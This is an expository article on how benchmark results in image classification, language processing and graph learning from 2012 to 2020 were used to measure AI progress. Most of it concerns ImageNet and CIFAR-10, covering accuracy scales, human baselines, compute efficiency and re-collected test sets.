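# Benchmark results in image classification, language processing and graph learning, 2012 to 2020, as measures of AI progress

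## What a benchmark performance series is and how its pace is read

A benchmark is a fixed dataset, task and scoring rule that researchers use to compare machine-learning models. Benchmarking became standard through DARPA, the American defence research agency, which had funded ambitious early work on translation and machine vision but struggled to judge whether it was making progress. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) recount in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that the agency responded in the late 1980s by setting narrow problems, providing public data for building models, and scoring the models on data not used to build them. A performance series plots the best score so far against the date. Between 2012 and 2020, these series were the usual evidence for how fast machine learning was progressing.

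Three of the fields that relied on benchmarks were image classification, language processing and graph learning. In image classification, a model names what a picture shows. The leading benchmark was ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and about 1.3 million training pictures. Language processing covers tasks on text, such as predicting the next word, translating a sentence or answering a question about a paragraph. Some of its best-known benchmarks, such as GLUE, combine results on several tasks into one score. Graph learning deals with networks of items that have their own properties and links to one another. In Cora, a small and much-used benchmark, the items are scientific papers, the links are citations, and the model assigns each paper to a subject.

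The period opens with AlexNet, the neural network that Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton presented in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012). It beat its competitors in that year's ImageNet contest by about 11 percentage points, and the Computer History Museum's *CHM Makes AlexNet Source Code Available to the Public* (2025) credits it with starting today's prevailing approach to AI. The closing date is less definite. An essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems traces the end of the ImageNet era to language processing, where the transformer, a network design that is easy to enlarge, replaced older designs and companies began training on whatever text they could collect from the web. After that, evaluators often could not know what data a model had been trained on, and a single model could attempt almost any task. The number of benchmarks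 with new records also stopped growing in 2020 after years of increase, as Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues found in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022).

### The parts of a benchmark

MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits, has all the parts in simple form. The training set is the data from which a model learns: 60,000 digits with their correct labels. The test set is the data that the organisers reserve for scoring, here another 10,000 digits. The metric turns a model's answers into a number. For MNIST it is accuracy, the share of digits that the model names correctly, or its complement, the error rate:

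error rate = (1/N) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

N is the number of test items, f(xᵢ) the model's answer on item i, yᵢ the listed label, and ℓ equals 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The state of the art is the best score reported by a given date. *Measuring the Progress of AI Research*, which Eckersley and Nasser compiled for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, lists an error rate of 0.21% as the state of the art for MNIST in June 2013.

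Few benchmarks have a usable range of 0% to 100%. The floor is the score of a trivial method, about 10% for guessing among ten digits and 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options. It can be much higher when the classes are unequal. If nine patients in ten are healthy, a rule that always answers "healthy" scores 90%. The ceiling is the best achievable score. If two test digits in a hundred are mislabeled, a model that reads every digit correctly scores 98%. Ambiguous data can also limit the score, because two people may write the same scrawl and mean different digits.

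A human baseline is the score of a particular group of people under stated conditions, for instance two colleagues who each label 1,000 digits with no time limit. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) mentions a 1991 comparison between neural networks and people on postal digits, and criticizes machine learning's "rather casual approach" to measuring human accuracy. Different people, or the same people with less time, could score differently, so the line marked "human" on a chart is much less certain than it looks.

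### From dated results to a series

Take an invented benchmark with ten equally common classes and 10,000 test images, and five invented results.

| Date | Accuracy | Training cost | Best so far? |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2013 | 70.0% | $500 | yes |
| October 2013 | 78.0% | $2,000 | yes |
| May 2014 | 75.0% | $50 | no |
| January 2015 | 80.0% | $40,000 | yes |
| June 2015 | 79.8% ± 0.3 | $3,000 | no |

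Only results that beat every earlier one enter the series, which leaves results of 70, 78 and 80. The series rises ten points in 22 months, an average of about 5.5 points a year, though eight of those points came in the first seven months.

The two missing rows matter. The May 2014 model reached 75% at a fortieth of the cost of the standing record, and a reader concerned with cost might consider it the best of the five results. The June 2015 team trained its model several times from different random starting points and reported the spread, while the January team reported one run. These figures don't show which method is better, even though one of them holds the record. A record is also the highest of many noisy scores, so it is probably partly due to luck. The table also omits the designs that each team tried and dropped on the way to its result.

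Real lists lose just as much when only the records are kept. Eckersley and Nasser's list for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny pictures in ten classes, has 55 results from July 2011 to July 2017. If only the best result on each date is counted, just nine were records when they appeared. The last, at 96.53% accuracy, dates from February 2015, and all 29 later entries fall below it. One of those, at 93.57%, comes from the paper that introduced residual networks, the design behind the winning entry in the 2015 ImageNet contest. The record curve alone would show no progress during one of the field's most productive years. Two of the 55 entries give a spread.

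The series left after this filter are short. Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, treated benchmark scores like the world records of speedrunners, who compete to finish a computer game as fast as possible. They gathered 1,552 improvements on 435 benchmarks from Papers With Code, the public repository that most such series come from. The longest series had 14 record results.

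### Points, errors and log-odds

Suppose model A improves from 70% to 80%, as in the invented series, and model B improves from 90% to 95% on a different benchmark. Which improved faster?

| | Accuracy | Gain in points | Share of errors removed | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% to 80% | 10 | 33% | 0.54 |
| Model B | 90% to 95% | 5 | 50% | 0.75 |

A gained 10 percentage points, twice as many as B. But B halved its error rate, from 10% to 5%, while A cut its error rate by a third, from 30% to 20%. B also gained more in log-odds, the natural logarithm of accuracy divided by error rate. A rose by 0.539, from ln(70/30) = 0.847 to ln(80/20) = 1.386, and B rose by 0.747, from ln(90/10) = 2.197 to ln(95/5) = 2.944.

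The gain in log-odds is the logarithm of the factor by which errors shrank plus the logarithm of the factor by which right answers grew. For B, these are ln 2 = 0.693 and ln(95/90) = 0.054. Near the top of the range, right answers have little room to grow, so the gain in log-odds comes almost entirely from the reduction in errors. Around 50%, the gain in log-odds is roughly proportional to the gain in percentage points. One point adds 0.04 there, compared with about 0.21 at 95%.

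The statisticians Hand and Friedman disagreed over the choice of scale. Hand (2006), in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, argued that newer classification methods had added little in practice. On one dataset, Segmentation, the error rate was 76% for a rule that always picks the most common class, 8.3% for linear discriminant analysis, perhaps the oldest formal method, and 1.4% for the best method Hand could find. Linear discriminant analysis therefore achieved 91% of the total reduction in error. Friedman (2006), in *Comment*, noted from the same table that it made nearly six times as many errors as the best method. If a zip code reader makes twice as many mistakes, Friedman wrote, the misdirected mail costs the post office twice as much. On a log-odds scale, which neither of them used, linear discriminant analysis achieves about two thirds of the improvement.

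"We are both right, of course," Hand answered in *Rejoinder* (2006). A ratio of error rates makes sense where the data hardly change, as with zip codes. In lending or fraud detection the population shifts, and a tenfold cut in errors, from 0.001 to 0.0001, can disappear with a slight change in who applies. Points suit someone who wants to know how many corrections an improvement saves: per hundred images, A's saves ten and B's saves five. Error reduction suits someone who wants to know what share of the corrections previously needed those savings represent.

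Error reduction assumes that an error rate of zero is possible. If wrong labels cap B at 96%, its removable error fell from six points to one, a reduction of five sixths rather than a half. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019) proposes dividing the reduction in error that a model achieves over a naive rule by the largest reduction achievable. Hand's 91% is a ratio of this type, with the best known method used as the ceiling.

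The choice of scale can change how fast progress appears to be. In Eckersley and Nasser's list of ImageNet contest winners, the error rate fell from 25.8% to 16.4% between 2011 and 2012, and from 3.0% to 2.3% between 2016 and 2017. The yearly gain in percentage points shrank more than twelvefold, which suggests that progress had nearly stopped by 2017. But the share of errors removed fell only from 36% to 25%, and the gain in log-odds fell by about half, from 0.57 to 0.29.

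The main argument for log-odds rests on an assumption about how scores arise. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) models a score as σ(α(C − D)), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is a slope that differs between benchmarks, and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. The log-odds of that score are α(C − D). Under this model, if capability grows steadily, accuracy follows an S-curve and log-odds rise in a straight line, so the flat top of the S is not evidence that capability growth has slowed.

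Some evidence supports using the log-odds scale. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021) compared models' accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 test with their accuracy on a newer one. A straight line accounted for 98.1% of the variation in plain accuracy and 99.8% in log-odds. For ImageNet, the figures were 98.4% and 99.6%. The probit scale, which is based on the normal curve, did almost as well as log-odds. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) also found that these two scales fit better than plain accuracy, most clearly where accuracies span a wide range. However, all the fits are good, the differences between them are small, and they concern only the relationship between results on two tests. They cannot show that equal steps in log-odds took equal ingenuity or brought equal benefit. More generally, Costa (2026) points out in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a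 Measurement Problem* that a score with an upper and a lower bound does not make log-odds or probit the uniquely correct scale.

Close to 100%, a few answers can also change the log-odds a lot, which is a weakness in practice. On a test of 10,000 images, going from 99.8% to 99.9% takes ten more correct answers and adds 0.69 to the log-odds, more than A gained with a thousand more correct answers. Ten mislabeled images could produce or hide that entire increase.

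Fogelson, Brown and colleagues argue in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) that the choice of scale depends on what the reader values. They ask whether cheap models will catch up with expensive ones. The gap in accuracy must eventually close, because nothing can exceed 100%, but the gap in the "number of nines" of reliability (99%, 99.9% and so on) may never close. For older curves, log-odds are a sensible default when a series covers a wide range and stays clear of its ceiling, and percentage points will do in the middle of the range. A conclusion about pace is doubtful if it holds on only one scale.

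### What a rising curve can support

Even the most modest claim, that scores rose, requires comparing like with like. A score depends on the model, the test version, the procedure, the computing budget and the scoring method, as Costa sets out. In image classification, a record set by a model that also trained on millions of outside pictures comes from a different experiment than a record set without them.

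A stronger claim is that models got better at the task itself, such as classifying images in general. Freiesleben and Zezulka divide the inference from score to task into steps, each with its own conditions. The score must first hold for new data of the same kind, which requires enough test items, drawn independently from one source and independent of the models. Researchers weakened that independence from the models in ImageNet's case by tuning their designs against the same images for years. The score must then hold on other benchmarks for the same task, and the benchmark must capture what the task means. The ImageNet contest counted an answer as correct if the listed label was among a model's first five guesses, so "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" would be fully correct for a picture of a miniature schnauzer.

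Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about how models rank much better than claims about their absolute error rates. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) reports that models' accuracies dropped on a new ImageNet test set but their ranking largely held. The ranking supports the claim that later models were better, but pace is harder to establish because it depends on the size of the differences between models, which a ranking doesn't show.

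The broadest claim is that AI in general advanced, which a benchmark curve can support only if it represents progress on tasks far outside its own test. Researchers did not pick benchmarks as a fair sample of such tasks. Ott and colleagues found that the most popular 5% of computer vision datasets appeared in as many papers as all the rest together, and they present their own maps as a study of benchmarking practice more than of gains in capability. Ho and colleagues place 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale by assuming that a single number can sum up a model's abilities, which they admit is false. Their method also needs models with scores on several benchmarks to link the tests. Between 2012 and 2020, an image classifier could not take a translation test, and a network trained on Cora's citations could not translate or classify images. A general claim about those years therefore rests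 on separate curves that rose over the same period, and on a judgement about how much of AI they cover.

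## ImageNet: accuracy from 2012 to 2020 and what raised it

ImageNet is a collection of 14.2 million photographs filed under 21,841 headings from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. The benchmark uses 1,000 of those headings as its classes. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) lists 50,000 validation images for tuning and, since 2012, 100,000 test images, in addition to the training images. The organisers collected candidate images from search engines and paid online workers to vote on whether each one showed the intended class. Each image has only one label, even if it shows several things, which is the main reason for scoring a model on its first five guesses.

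The organisers drew the classes at random, removed the most obscure, and in 2012 replaced 90 of them with dog breeds to test finer distinctions. About 120 of the 1,000 classes are now dog breeds, so roughly one test image in eight shows a dog that the model must identify by breed.

The yearly ImageNet contest began in 2010. Teams sent their answers to a server, and from 2011 the organisers kept the test labels secret. *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2017) reports 35 entries in the first year, 172 in 2016 and 115 in 2017. The 2017 workshop, *beyond ilsvrc* (ImageNet, 2017), marked the last of the competitions, and the organisers handed the tasks to Kaggle, a website for data-science contests.

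### The contest winners

The figures below are for teams that used only the supplied training images. Those up to 2014 come from Russakovsky and colleagues, and the one for 2016 comes from Eckersley and Nasser's list.

| Year | Winner | Top-5 error | Points gained | Share of errors removed | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | 28.2% | | | |
| 2011 | XRCE | 25.8% | 2.4 | 9% | 0.12 |
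| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% | 9.4 | 36% | 0.57 |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 4.7 | 29% | 0.39 |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% | 5.0 | 43% | 0.61 |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% | 3.1 | 47% | 0.66 |
| 2016 | Trimps-Soushen | 2.99% | 0.6 | 16% | 0.18 |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% | 0.7 | 25% | 0.29 |

The winners of 2010 and 2011 used hand-designed features, such as summaries of the edges in small patches of a picture, and trained a fairly simple classifier on them. AlexNet learned its features directly from the pixels. It had 60 million adjustable parameters and, according to ImageNet's published contest results, trained on two graphics processors for about a week. Clarifai averaged several large networks of the same general type as AlexNet. GoogLeNet was deeper and wider than its predecessors but used extra layers to limit computation.

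ResNet was designed to make very deep networks easier to train. Each block learns a correction to add to its input, which is easier than learning a whole new representation. He, Zhang and colleagues used this design to train networks of up to 152 layers (*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, 2015). Trimps-Soushen combined several existing designs. SENet added a small block that summarizes the whole image and uses the summary to strengthen some features and weaken others (*Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks*, 2017).

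Two comparisons suggest that the 2012 jump in accuracy was real, even though the classes changed between 2010 and 2012. The 2012 runner-up, which still used hand-designed features, had an error of 26.2%, about the same as the previous year's winner. Krizhevsky and colleagues also ran their network on the 2010 test, where its error was 17.0%, 8.7 points lower than the 25.7% of the best earlier method on the same images. With 100,000 test images, chance in their selection is also only a small concern. Russakovsky and colleagues put a 99.9% confidence interval of 6.40% to 6.92% around GoogLeNet's error, while the interval for that year's runner-up begins at 7.05%.

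Progress slowed in the last two contests, after 2015, whether measured in percentage points, error reduction or log-odds. Log-odds rose by about 0.56 a year from 2012 to 2015 and by 0.24 a year from 2015 to 2017. Only percentage points also show a slowdown before 2015. Gains on that scale were largest in 2012, while gains in error reduction and log-odds were largest in 2014 and 2015.

Wrong labels could explain part of the later slowdown. Russakovsky and colleagues found five wrong labels in 1,500 test images, or 0.3%. Subtracting 0.3 percentage points from the 2016 and 2017 error rates raises the relative reduction between them only from 25% to about 27%. The 0.3% estimate rests on just five cases, though, and later relabeling projects found many more doubtful images.

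The table also overstates the accuracy of individual networks, because most of the winners from 2012 on averaged the predictions of several. A single AlexNet had a top-5 error of 18.2% on the validation images, compared with 16.4% for five together. A single ResNet-152 had an error of 5.5%, and the winning ResNet ensemble had 3.57% on the test images.

### The human figure of 5.1%

Charts of this series usually include a line at about 5% for human performance, which is the error rate of one person. Russakovsky and colleagues built a web page that showed a test image beside the 1,000 classes, each with 13 example pictures, and asked the user to choose five classes. Their first annotator practiced on 500 images and then labeled 1,500, at about one a minute, with an error of 5.1%. GoogLeNet's error on the same images was 6.8%. A second annotator practiced on 100 images, labeled 258, and had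 an error of 12.0%, compared with GoogLeNet's 5.8% on that sample.

Both annotators were experts in the sense that they had studied the list of classes. Russakovsky and colleagues found the task extremely hard for untrained people, mainly because such people do not know which labels exist. Not knowing that a class was an option caused nearly half of the second annotator's errors and even 24% of the first annotator's. Another 37% of the first annotator's errors came from fine distinctions, such as between breeds of dog. Small or thin objects caused about a fifth of GoogLeNet's errors but none of the human errors in the sample.

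The 5.1% is also imprecise. With 1,500 images, the usual 95% interval runs from about 4.0% to 6.2%, and it doesn't account for differences between annotators. When Russakovsky and colleagues counted an image as correct if either annotator got it right, the error on the 204 images that both had labeled fell to 2.4%. The human error rate could therefore be 2.4%, 5.1% or 12.0%, depending on who labels the images and how their answers are combined. Karpathy, who wrote the labeling page, attributes the 5.1% to "our best annotators" after a lot of training.

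The first published result below the human error rate of 5.1% came in February 2015, when *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reported an error of 4.94%. *Batch Normalization* (2015) reported 4.82% the same month. Some accounts, including the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), instead credit ResNet, which came ten months later. Given the uncertainty in the human figure, neither February result is distinguishable from 5.1%. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* also cautions that its result does not mean machine vision beats human vision at recognising objects in general. The comparison supports the claim that by 2015 the best systems matched one well-practised person at choosing among these 1,000 labels and were much better than people at identifying dog breeds.

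### Top-1 accuracy and extra training data

After the contest ended, researchers mostly compared models by top-1 accuracy on the 50,000 validation images. This measure leaves more room for improvement, but the validation labels are public, which makes it easier to tune a model to the test. The next table lists leading single networks. The figures for ResNet-152 and SENet-154 are from *Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks* and a survey, *Advancements in Image Classification using Convolutional Neural Network* (2019).

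| Year | ImageNet training images only | Top-1 accuracy | With extra training data | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | AlexNet | 59.3% | AlexNet with the wider ImageNet collection | 61.0% |
| 2015 | ResNet-152 | 78.7% | – | – |
| 2017 | SENet-154 | 82.7% | – | – |
| 2018 | – | – | ResNeXt-101 with 940 million Instagram photos | 85.4% |
| 2019 | EfficientNet-B7 | 84.3% | – | – |
| 2020 | FixEfficientNet-B8 | 85.7% | ViT-H/14 with about 300 million labeled images | 88.55% |

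Small differences in this table mean little because the testing procedure varies. For example, testing ResNet-152 on 320-pixel crops instead of 224-pixel crops raises its accuracy from 77.0% to 78.7% with no change to the network.

Top-1 accuracy was lower before AlexNet. On the 2010 ImageNet test, the winning method reached 52.9% and the best later method with hand-designed features reached 54.3%, compared with 62.5% for AlexNet.

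In the early years extra data made little difference. AlexNet's team also entered a version first trained on the wider ImageNet collection, and its top-5 error was 15.3% instead of 16.4%. Clarifai lowered its error by half a point in the same way in 2013. In 2014 the organisers ran a separate track for outside data, and its winner had an error of 11.4%, compared with GoogLeNet's 6.7% on the supplied images alone. This shows that having the right network mattered more at that stage, though not that extra data did harm, since the teams were different.

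By 2018 the two curves had separated, as the yearly pace shows.

| Period | Points a year | Errors removed a year | Log-odds a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2015 | 6.5 | 19% | 0.31 |
| 2015–2017 | 2.0 | 10% | 0.13 |
| 2017–2020, ImageNet images only | 1.0 | 6% | 0.08 |
| 2017–2020, extra data allowed | 2.0 | 13% | 0.16 |

Whether ImageNet progress kept slowing after 2017 depends on whether models trained on extra data are counted. Among models trained only on the supplied images, the pace of improvement fell by roughly half on every measure. With extra data allowed, the pace held steady in percentage points and rose slightly in error reduction and log-odds. A chart that combines the two groups would hide this difference.

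The gap of almost three points in 2020 cannot be credited to data alone, because the models also differ in design and size. Xie, Luong and colleagues (2020) provide a cleaner comparison in *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*. They used a trained network to label 300 million unlabeled pictures, trained a larger network on the result, and repeated the process until they reached 88.4% accuracy. Of the 3.4 points gained over their starting network, they attribute 0.5 to the larger size and 2.9 to the training method with its extra pictures.

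The effects of design and data also depend on each other. ViT-H/14 is a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the design and reported that vision transformers trained on ImageNet alone, without strong safeguards against overfitting, scored a few points below ResNets of similar size. They outperformed ResNets only when trained on far more images, so a comparison limited to ImageNet training would have missed the advantage of one of the period's most important designs.

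### The compute needed to match AlexNet

Accuracy can rise because researchers have better methods or because they use more computation. To separate the two, Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, measured how much training computation each later design needed to match the 79.1% top-5 accuracy of an AlexNet they trained themselves. For each design, they multiplied the arithmetic operations per training image by the number of images in the training set and the number of passes through it needed to reach that accuracy.

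| Design | Reduction in training compute, relative to AlexNet |
|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 4.3 times |
| MobileNet v1 | 11 times |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 21 times |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 25 times |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 44 times |

EfficientNet-B0, from 2019, needed 22 times fewer passes and half as much arithmetic per pass, which together give the factor of 44. At that rate, the required compute halved every 16 months. Moore's law, the historical trend in computer chips, would have made hardware about 11 times more efficient over the same period. Hernandez and Brown credit the gain to several ideas, including residual connections, sparser networks, automated search for designs, better-chosen network sizes and batch normalization, which rescales signals inside a network to make training more stable. They did not isolate how much each contributed.

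The factor of 44 depends on the accuracy target and the training settings. Their AlexNet reached 78.8% after 62 passes and needed the rest of its 90 passes to gain the last 0.3 points. A target of 78.8% would have reduced the factor to 30. For most of the newer networks, changing the size of the training steps more smoothly often improved the measured efficiency two- to fourfold while barely affecting final accuracy. Developers had tuned these networks for final accuracy rather than for reaching AlexNet's level quickly, so tuning them for speed could only have increased the factor.

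A deeper limitation, which Hernandez and Brown stress, is that the method measures only the computation needed to repeat an old result. It leaves out the advance made by AlexNet itself, although reaching the same accuracy with the methods of 2011 might have taken an enormous amount of computation, if it was possible at all. They suspect that such new capabilities make up a larger part of progress than the efficiency gains they could observe. When they repeated the measurement at the accuracy of ResNet-50, a smaller ResNet, they found that the computation needed fell tenfold in about four years, halving every 17 months. This is close to the rate they found for AlexNet's accuracy, which is some evidence that the rate doesn't depend much on the target. The rate may differ for other tasks, and their translation results suggest a faster one.

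### Shares of algorithms, compute and data

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) took a statistical approach in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*. They collected published ImageNet results for more than a hundred models, with at most three from each paper, and estimated training compute from each paper's description. They left out reimplementations of older models and models from automated design searches. The second rule would exclude EfficientNet, the last and best point in Hernandez and Brown's series. The two studies therefore use rather different samples as well as different methods.

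In their model, top-1 accuracy P follows from an effective compute budget C and an effective data budget D:

log-odds(P) = log-odds(σ(C) × σ(D)) + noise

C = α₁ + α_year × (year − 2012) + α_compute × ln(compute)

D = β₁ + β_year × (year − 2012) + β_data × ln(images)

Here σ is the same S-shaped function that Ho and colleagues use. If σ(C) is 0.90 and σ(D) is 0.95, the predicted accuracy is 0.90 × 0.95, or 85.5%. A shortage of either compute or data can limit accuracy, and more of the other cannot fully make up for it. The year terms represent better algorithms, which let the same compute or the same pictures produce higher accuracy in 2020 than in 2012.

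The halving time follows from two of the estimates. One year of algorithmic progress adds 0.159 to C, and doubling the compute adds 0.154 × ln 2, or 0.107. A year of algorithmic progress therefore raises C as much as about one and a half doublings of compute, or one doubling every eight months. Erdil and Besiroglu report just under nine months, the average after refitting the model to resampled data, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 25 months.

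That interval gives very different results when compounded over the eight years from 2012 to 2020. If the compute needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months, it fell by a factor of about 1,600. The factor is 14 if the halving time was 25 months, and 17 million if it was 4 months. Hernandez and Brown's estimate of 16 months, which gives a factor of 64, is well inside the range. The data support the claim that algorithms improved substantially, but they give only a rough estimate of the rate.

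Erdil and Besiroglu offer two explanations for why their central estimate is faster than Hernandez and Brown's. The first is that old methods can reach AlexNet's accuracy with a moderate increase in compute but might need almost unlimited compute to reach the hardest targets, which makes the gain from new methods look much larger there. In their model, the halving time drops from 7.7 months at 60% top-1 accuracy to 6.7 at 80% and 0.7 at 88%. But this can't account for much of the disagreement, since even at 60%, close to AlexNet's level, the halving time is less than half of Hernandez and Brown's 16 months. The second explanation is that reimplementing an old network with modern software adds improvements the original lacked, which makes the measured progress look smaller. That seems plausible, though neither study tests it.

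Erdil and Besiroglu used Shapley values to divide the accuracy gains among the three causes. The credit each cause receives depends on the order in which one adds them. Going from AlexNet to a later model, one can update the compute first, then the data, then the algorithms, or use any of the five other orders. A cause's Shapley value is its average credit over all six.

| From | To | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
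|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | none |
| AlexNet | ViT-H/14 | 44% | 44% | 12% |
| ResNet-50 | ViT-H/14 | 35% | 43% | 21% |
| ResNeXt-101 | BiT-L | 25% | 50% | 25% |

BiT-L is a large Google network that also trained on about 300 million extra pictures. *Revisiting algorithmic progress* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) attributes roughly 45% of the gains over the whole period to algorithms, 45% to compute and 10% to data. The shares barely change when gains are measured in log-odds instead of percentage points. They do change over time, with algorithms mattering most in the early years and compute and data mattering more later, which fits the widening gap between the ImageNet-only and extra-data curves. Training on 300 million pictures also takes more computation, and this method credits the resulting gain to compute, so the data share may look small beside that gap.

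The algorithm share deserves the most caution because nobody measured algorithms directly. It is the improvement over time that remains after accounting for compute and the number of images, so it would also include gains from better image quality and from years of tuning against the same validation images. The model also assumes a constant yearly rate of progress, and Erdil and Besiroglu warn that they cannot tell from their data whether the true rate was constant. The published results are also inconsistent. They list error reductions of 23.7 points from AlexNet to ResNet-50 and 10.9 from ResNet-50 to ViT-H/14, which should total 34.6, but they list only 24.8 from AlexNet to ViT-H/14. The finding that algorithms and compute contributed roughly equally over the whole period is easier to trust than any single row.

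### ImageNet accuracy since 2020

After 2020, record top-1 accuracy rose slowly into the low nineties. Google's CoCa, trained on billions of labeled and captioned images, reached 91.0% in 2022, about two and a half points above ViT-H/14. Public tracking of these records has since lapsed. Our World in Data's *ImageNet* (2024) took its figures from Papers With Code and last updated them in July 2024, and Papers With Code closed the following year. *Introduction to Computer Vision* describes the benchmark's job as "essentially done" by 2017.

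Leading developers have largely stopped reporting ImageNet scores for their general-purpose models. In their reports on Gemini (2023) and Claude 3 (2024), Google and Anthropic tested image understanding with questions about charts, documents and diagrams. ImageNet scores remain common in research on image encoders, such as Meta's DINOv3 (2025), which turn pictures into numbers for other systems to use. These scores usually measure how well a simple classifier performs on the encoder's output, so they do not directly continue the 2012 to 2020 series.

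## ImageNet and CIFAR-10: new test images and corrected labels

Researchers tuned models against the same ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test images for years, so some designs may have scored well only because they suited those images, a problem called adaptive overfitting. If it was common, part of the rise in scores on each benchmark was not progress at recognising images in general. From 2018 on, several groups checked for this by testing existing models on new images or by relabeling the old ones.

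### The CIFAR-10 series

CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels, divided equally among ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck. Models train on 50,000 of them and are tested on the rest. Training takes little compute, so researchers have probably tuned models against this test even more than against ImageNet. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* scored published models or retrained them from published code. The table gives its results, with each model's accuracy on a new test in the last column.

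| Year of design | Model | Original test | New test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before deep networks | Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% |
| 2012 | cuda-convnet | 88.5% | 77.5% |
| 2014 | VGG | 93.0% | 84.9% |
| 2015 | ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% |
| 2016 | Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% |
| 2017 | Shake-Shake with Cutout | 97.1% | 93.0% |
| 2018 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% |

The same team scored every model in the table in the same way, so the results are easier to compare than published claims, although not every model set a record. The error rate on the original test fell from 11.5% in 2012 to 1.6% in 2018.

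### Rebuilding the tests

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018), in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, collected about 2,000 new pictures that no designer could have tuned a model against. The original pictures came from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million web pictures sorted by search word, and the team traced each original picture to its search word. The mix of search words matters, since the most common one in the airplane class is "stealth bomber". One author took the role of the original student labelers and picked about 9,000 candidates under the original instructions, and another removed the unclear ones. The team then drew a final sample with the original mix of search words, removed near-duplicates, and ran no classifier until the set was complete.

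All 30 models were less accurate on the new images. The best model lost about 4 percentage points, and the widely used VGG and ResNet designs lost about 8. Retuning the models' settings recovered only about 0.6 points.

The team repeated the exercise for ImageNet in 2019 with 10,000 new pictures from the photo site Flickr. Paid online workers confirmed the classes. Top-1 accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points. For the best model, PNASNet, it fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, about the level of the 2013 contest winner.

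*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* splits such a fall into three parts:

L(S) − L(S′) = [L(S) − L(D)] + [L(D) − L(D′)] + [L(D′) − L(S′)]

L is a model's error rate, S and S′ are the old and new tests, and D and D′ are the populations of pictures they were drawn from. The first bracket is adaptation to the old test, the second is any difference between the two kinds of picture, and the third is chance. With 10,000 pictures, chance accounts for about one point at most. To separate the other two, the team compared older models with newer ones. If years of tuning had inflated the scores, the newest models should have lost the most, since they had benefited from the most tuning.

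Instead, they lost the least. A straight line fits the results on each benchmark:

CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7%

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2%

Each one-point gain on the original test went with a gain of 1.69 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.11 points on the new ImageNet images. The team concluded that adaptation to the original tests was unlikely to have caused the drops in accuracy, but they could not rule out that it had inflated every model's score by a similar amount.

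The slopes above one depend on the choice of scale, however. A harder test leaves more points to gain.

| Comparison | Test | Points gained | Errors removed | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, cuda-convnet to PyramidNet | Original | 9.9 | 86% | 2.08 |
| | New | 18.0 | 80% | 1.82 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet to PNASNet | Original | 26.4 | 61% | 1.32 |
| | New | 28.2 | 50% | 1.20 |

The models improved slightly less on the new pictures than on the old ones, measured by the share of errors removed or by log-odds. This does not show adaptation either. In the team's simple illustrative model, a classifier of skill s has accuracy Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1)), where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the pictures' difficulty and Φ is the cumulative normal curve. On the probit scale, results on the old pictures (subscript 1) and the new ones (subscript 2) then fall on a line with slope √(σ₁²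 + 1)/√(σ₂² + 1). The slope is below one whenever the new pictures vary more in difficulty, even if nobody tuned anything. On every scale, later models do much better than earlier ones on pictures their designers had never seen.

### Near-duplicates in CIFAR

A model can also score well by memorizing training pictures that reappear in the test set. To find these, Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do we train on test data?*, trained a small network and used it to match each test picture with the most similar training picture. One person then inspected the pairs, starting with the most similar and stopping after 20 in a row were clearly different. In CIFAR-10, 286 test pictures had a duplicate in the training set and 39 had one within the test set, together 3.25% of the test set. In CIFAR-100, a related benchmark with 100 classes, the share was about 10%. Most duplicate pairs came from the same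 photograph, with changes such as a shift in colour or position.

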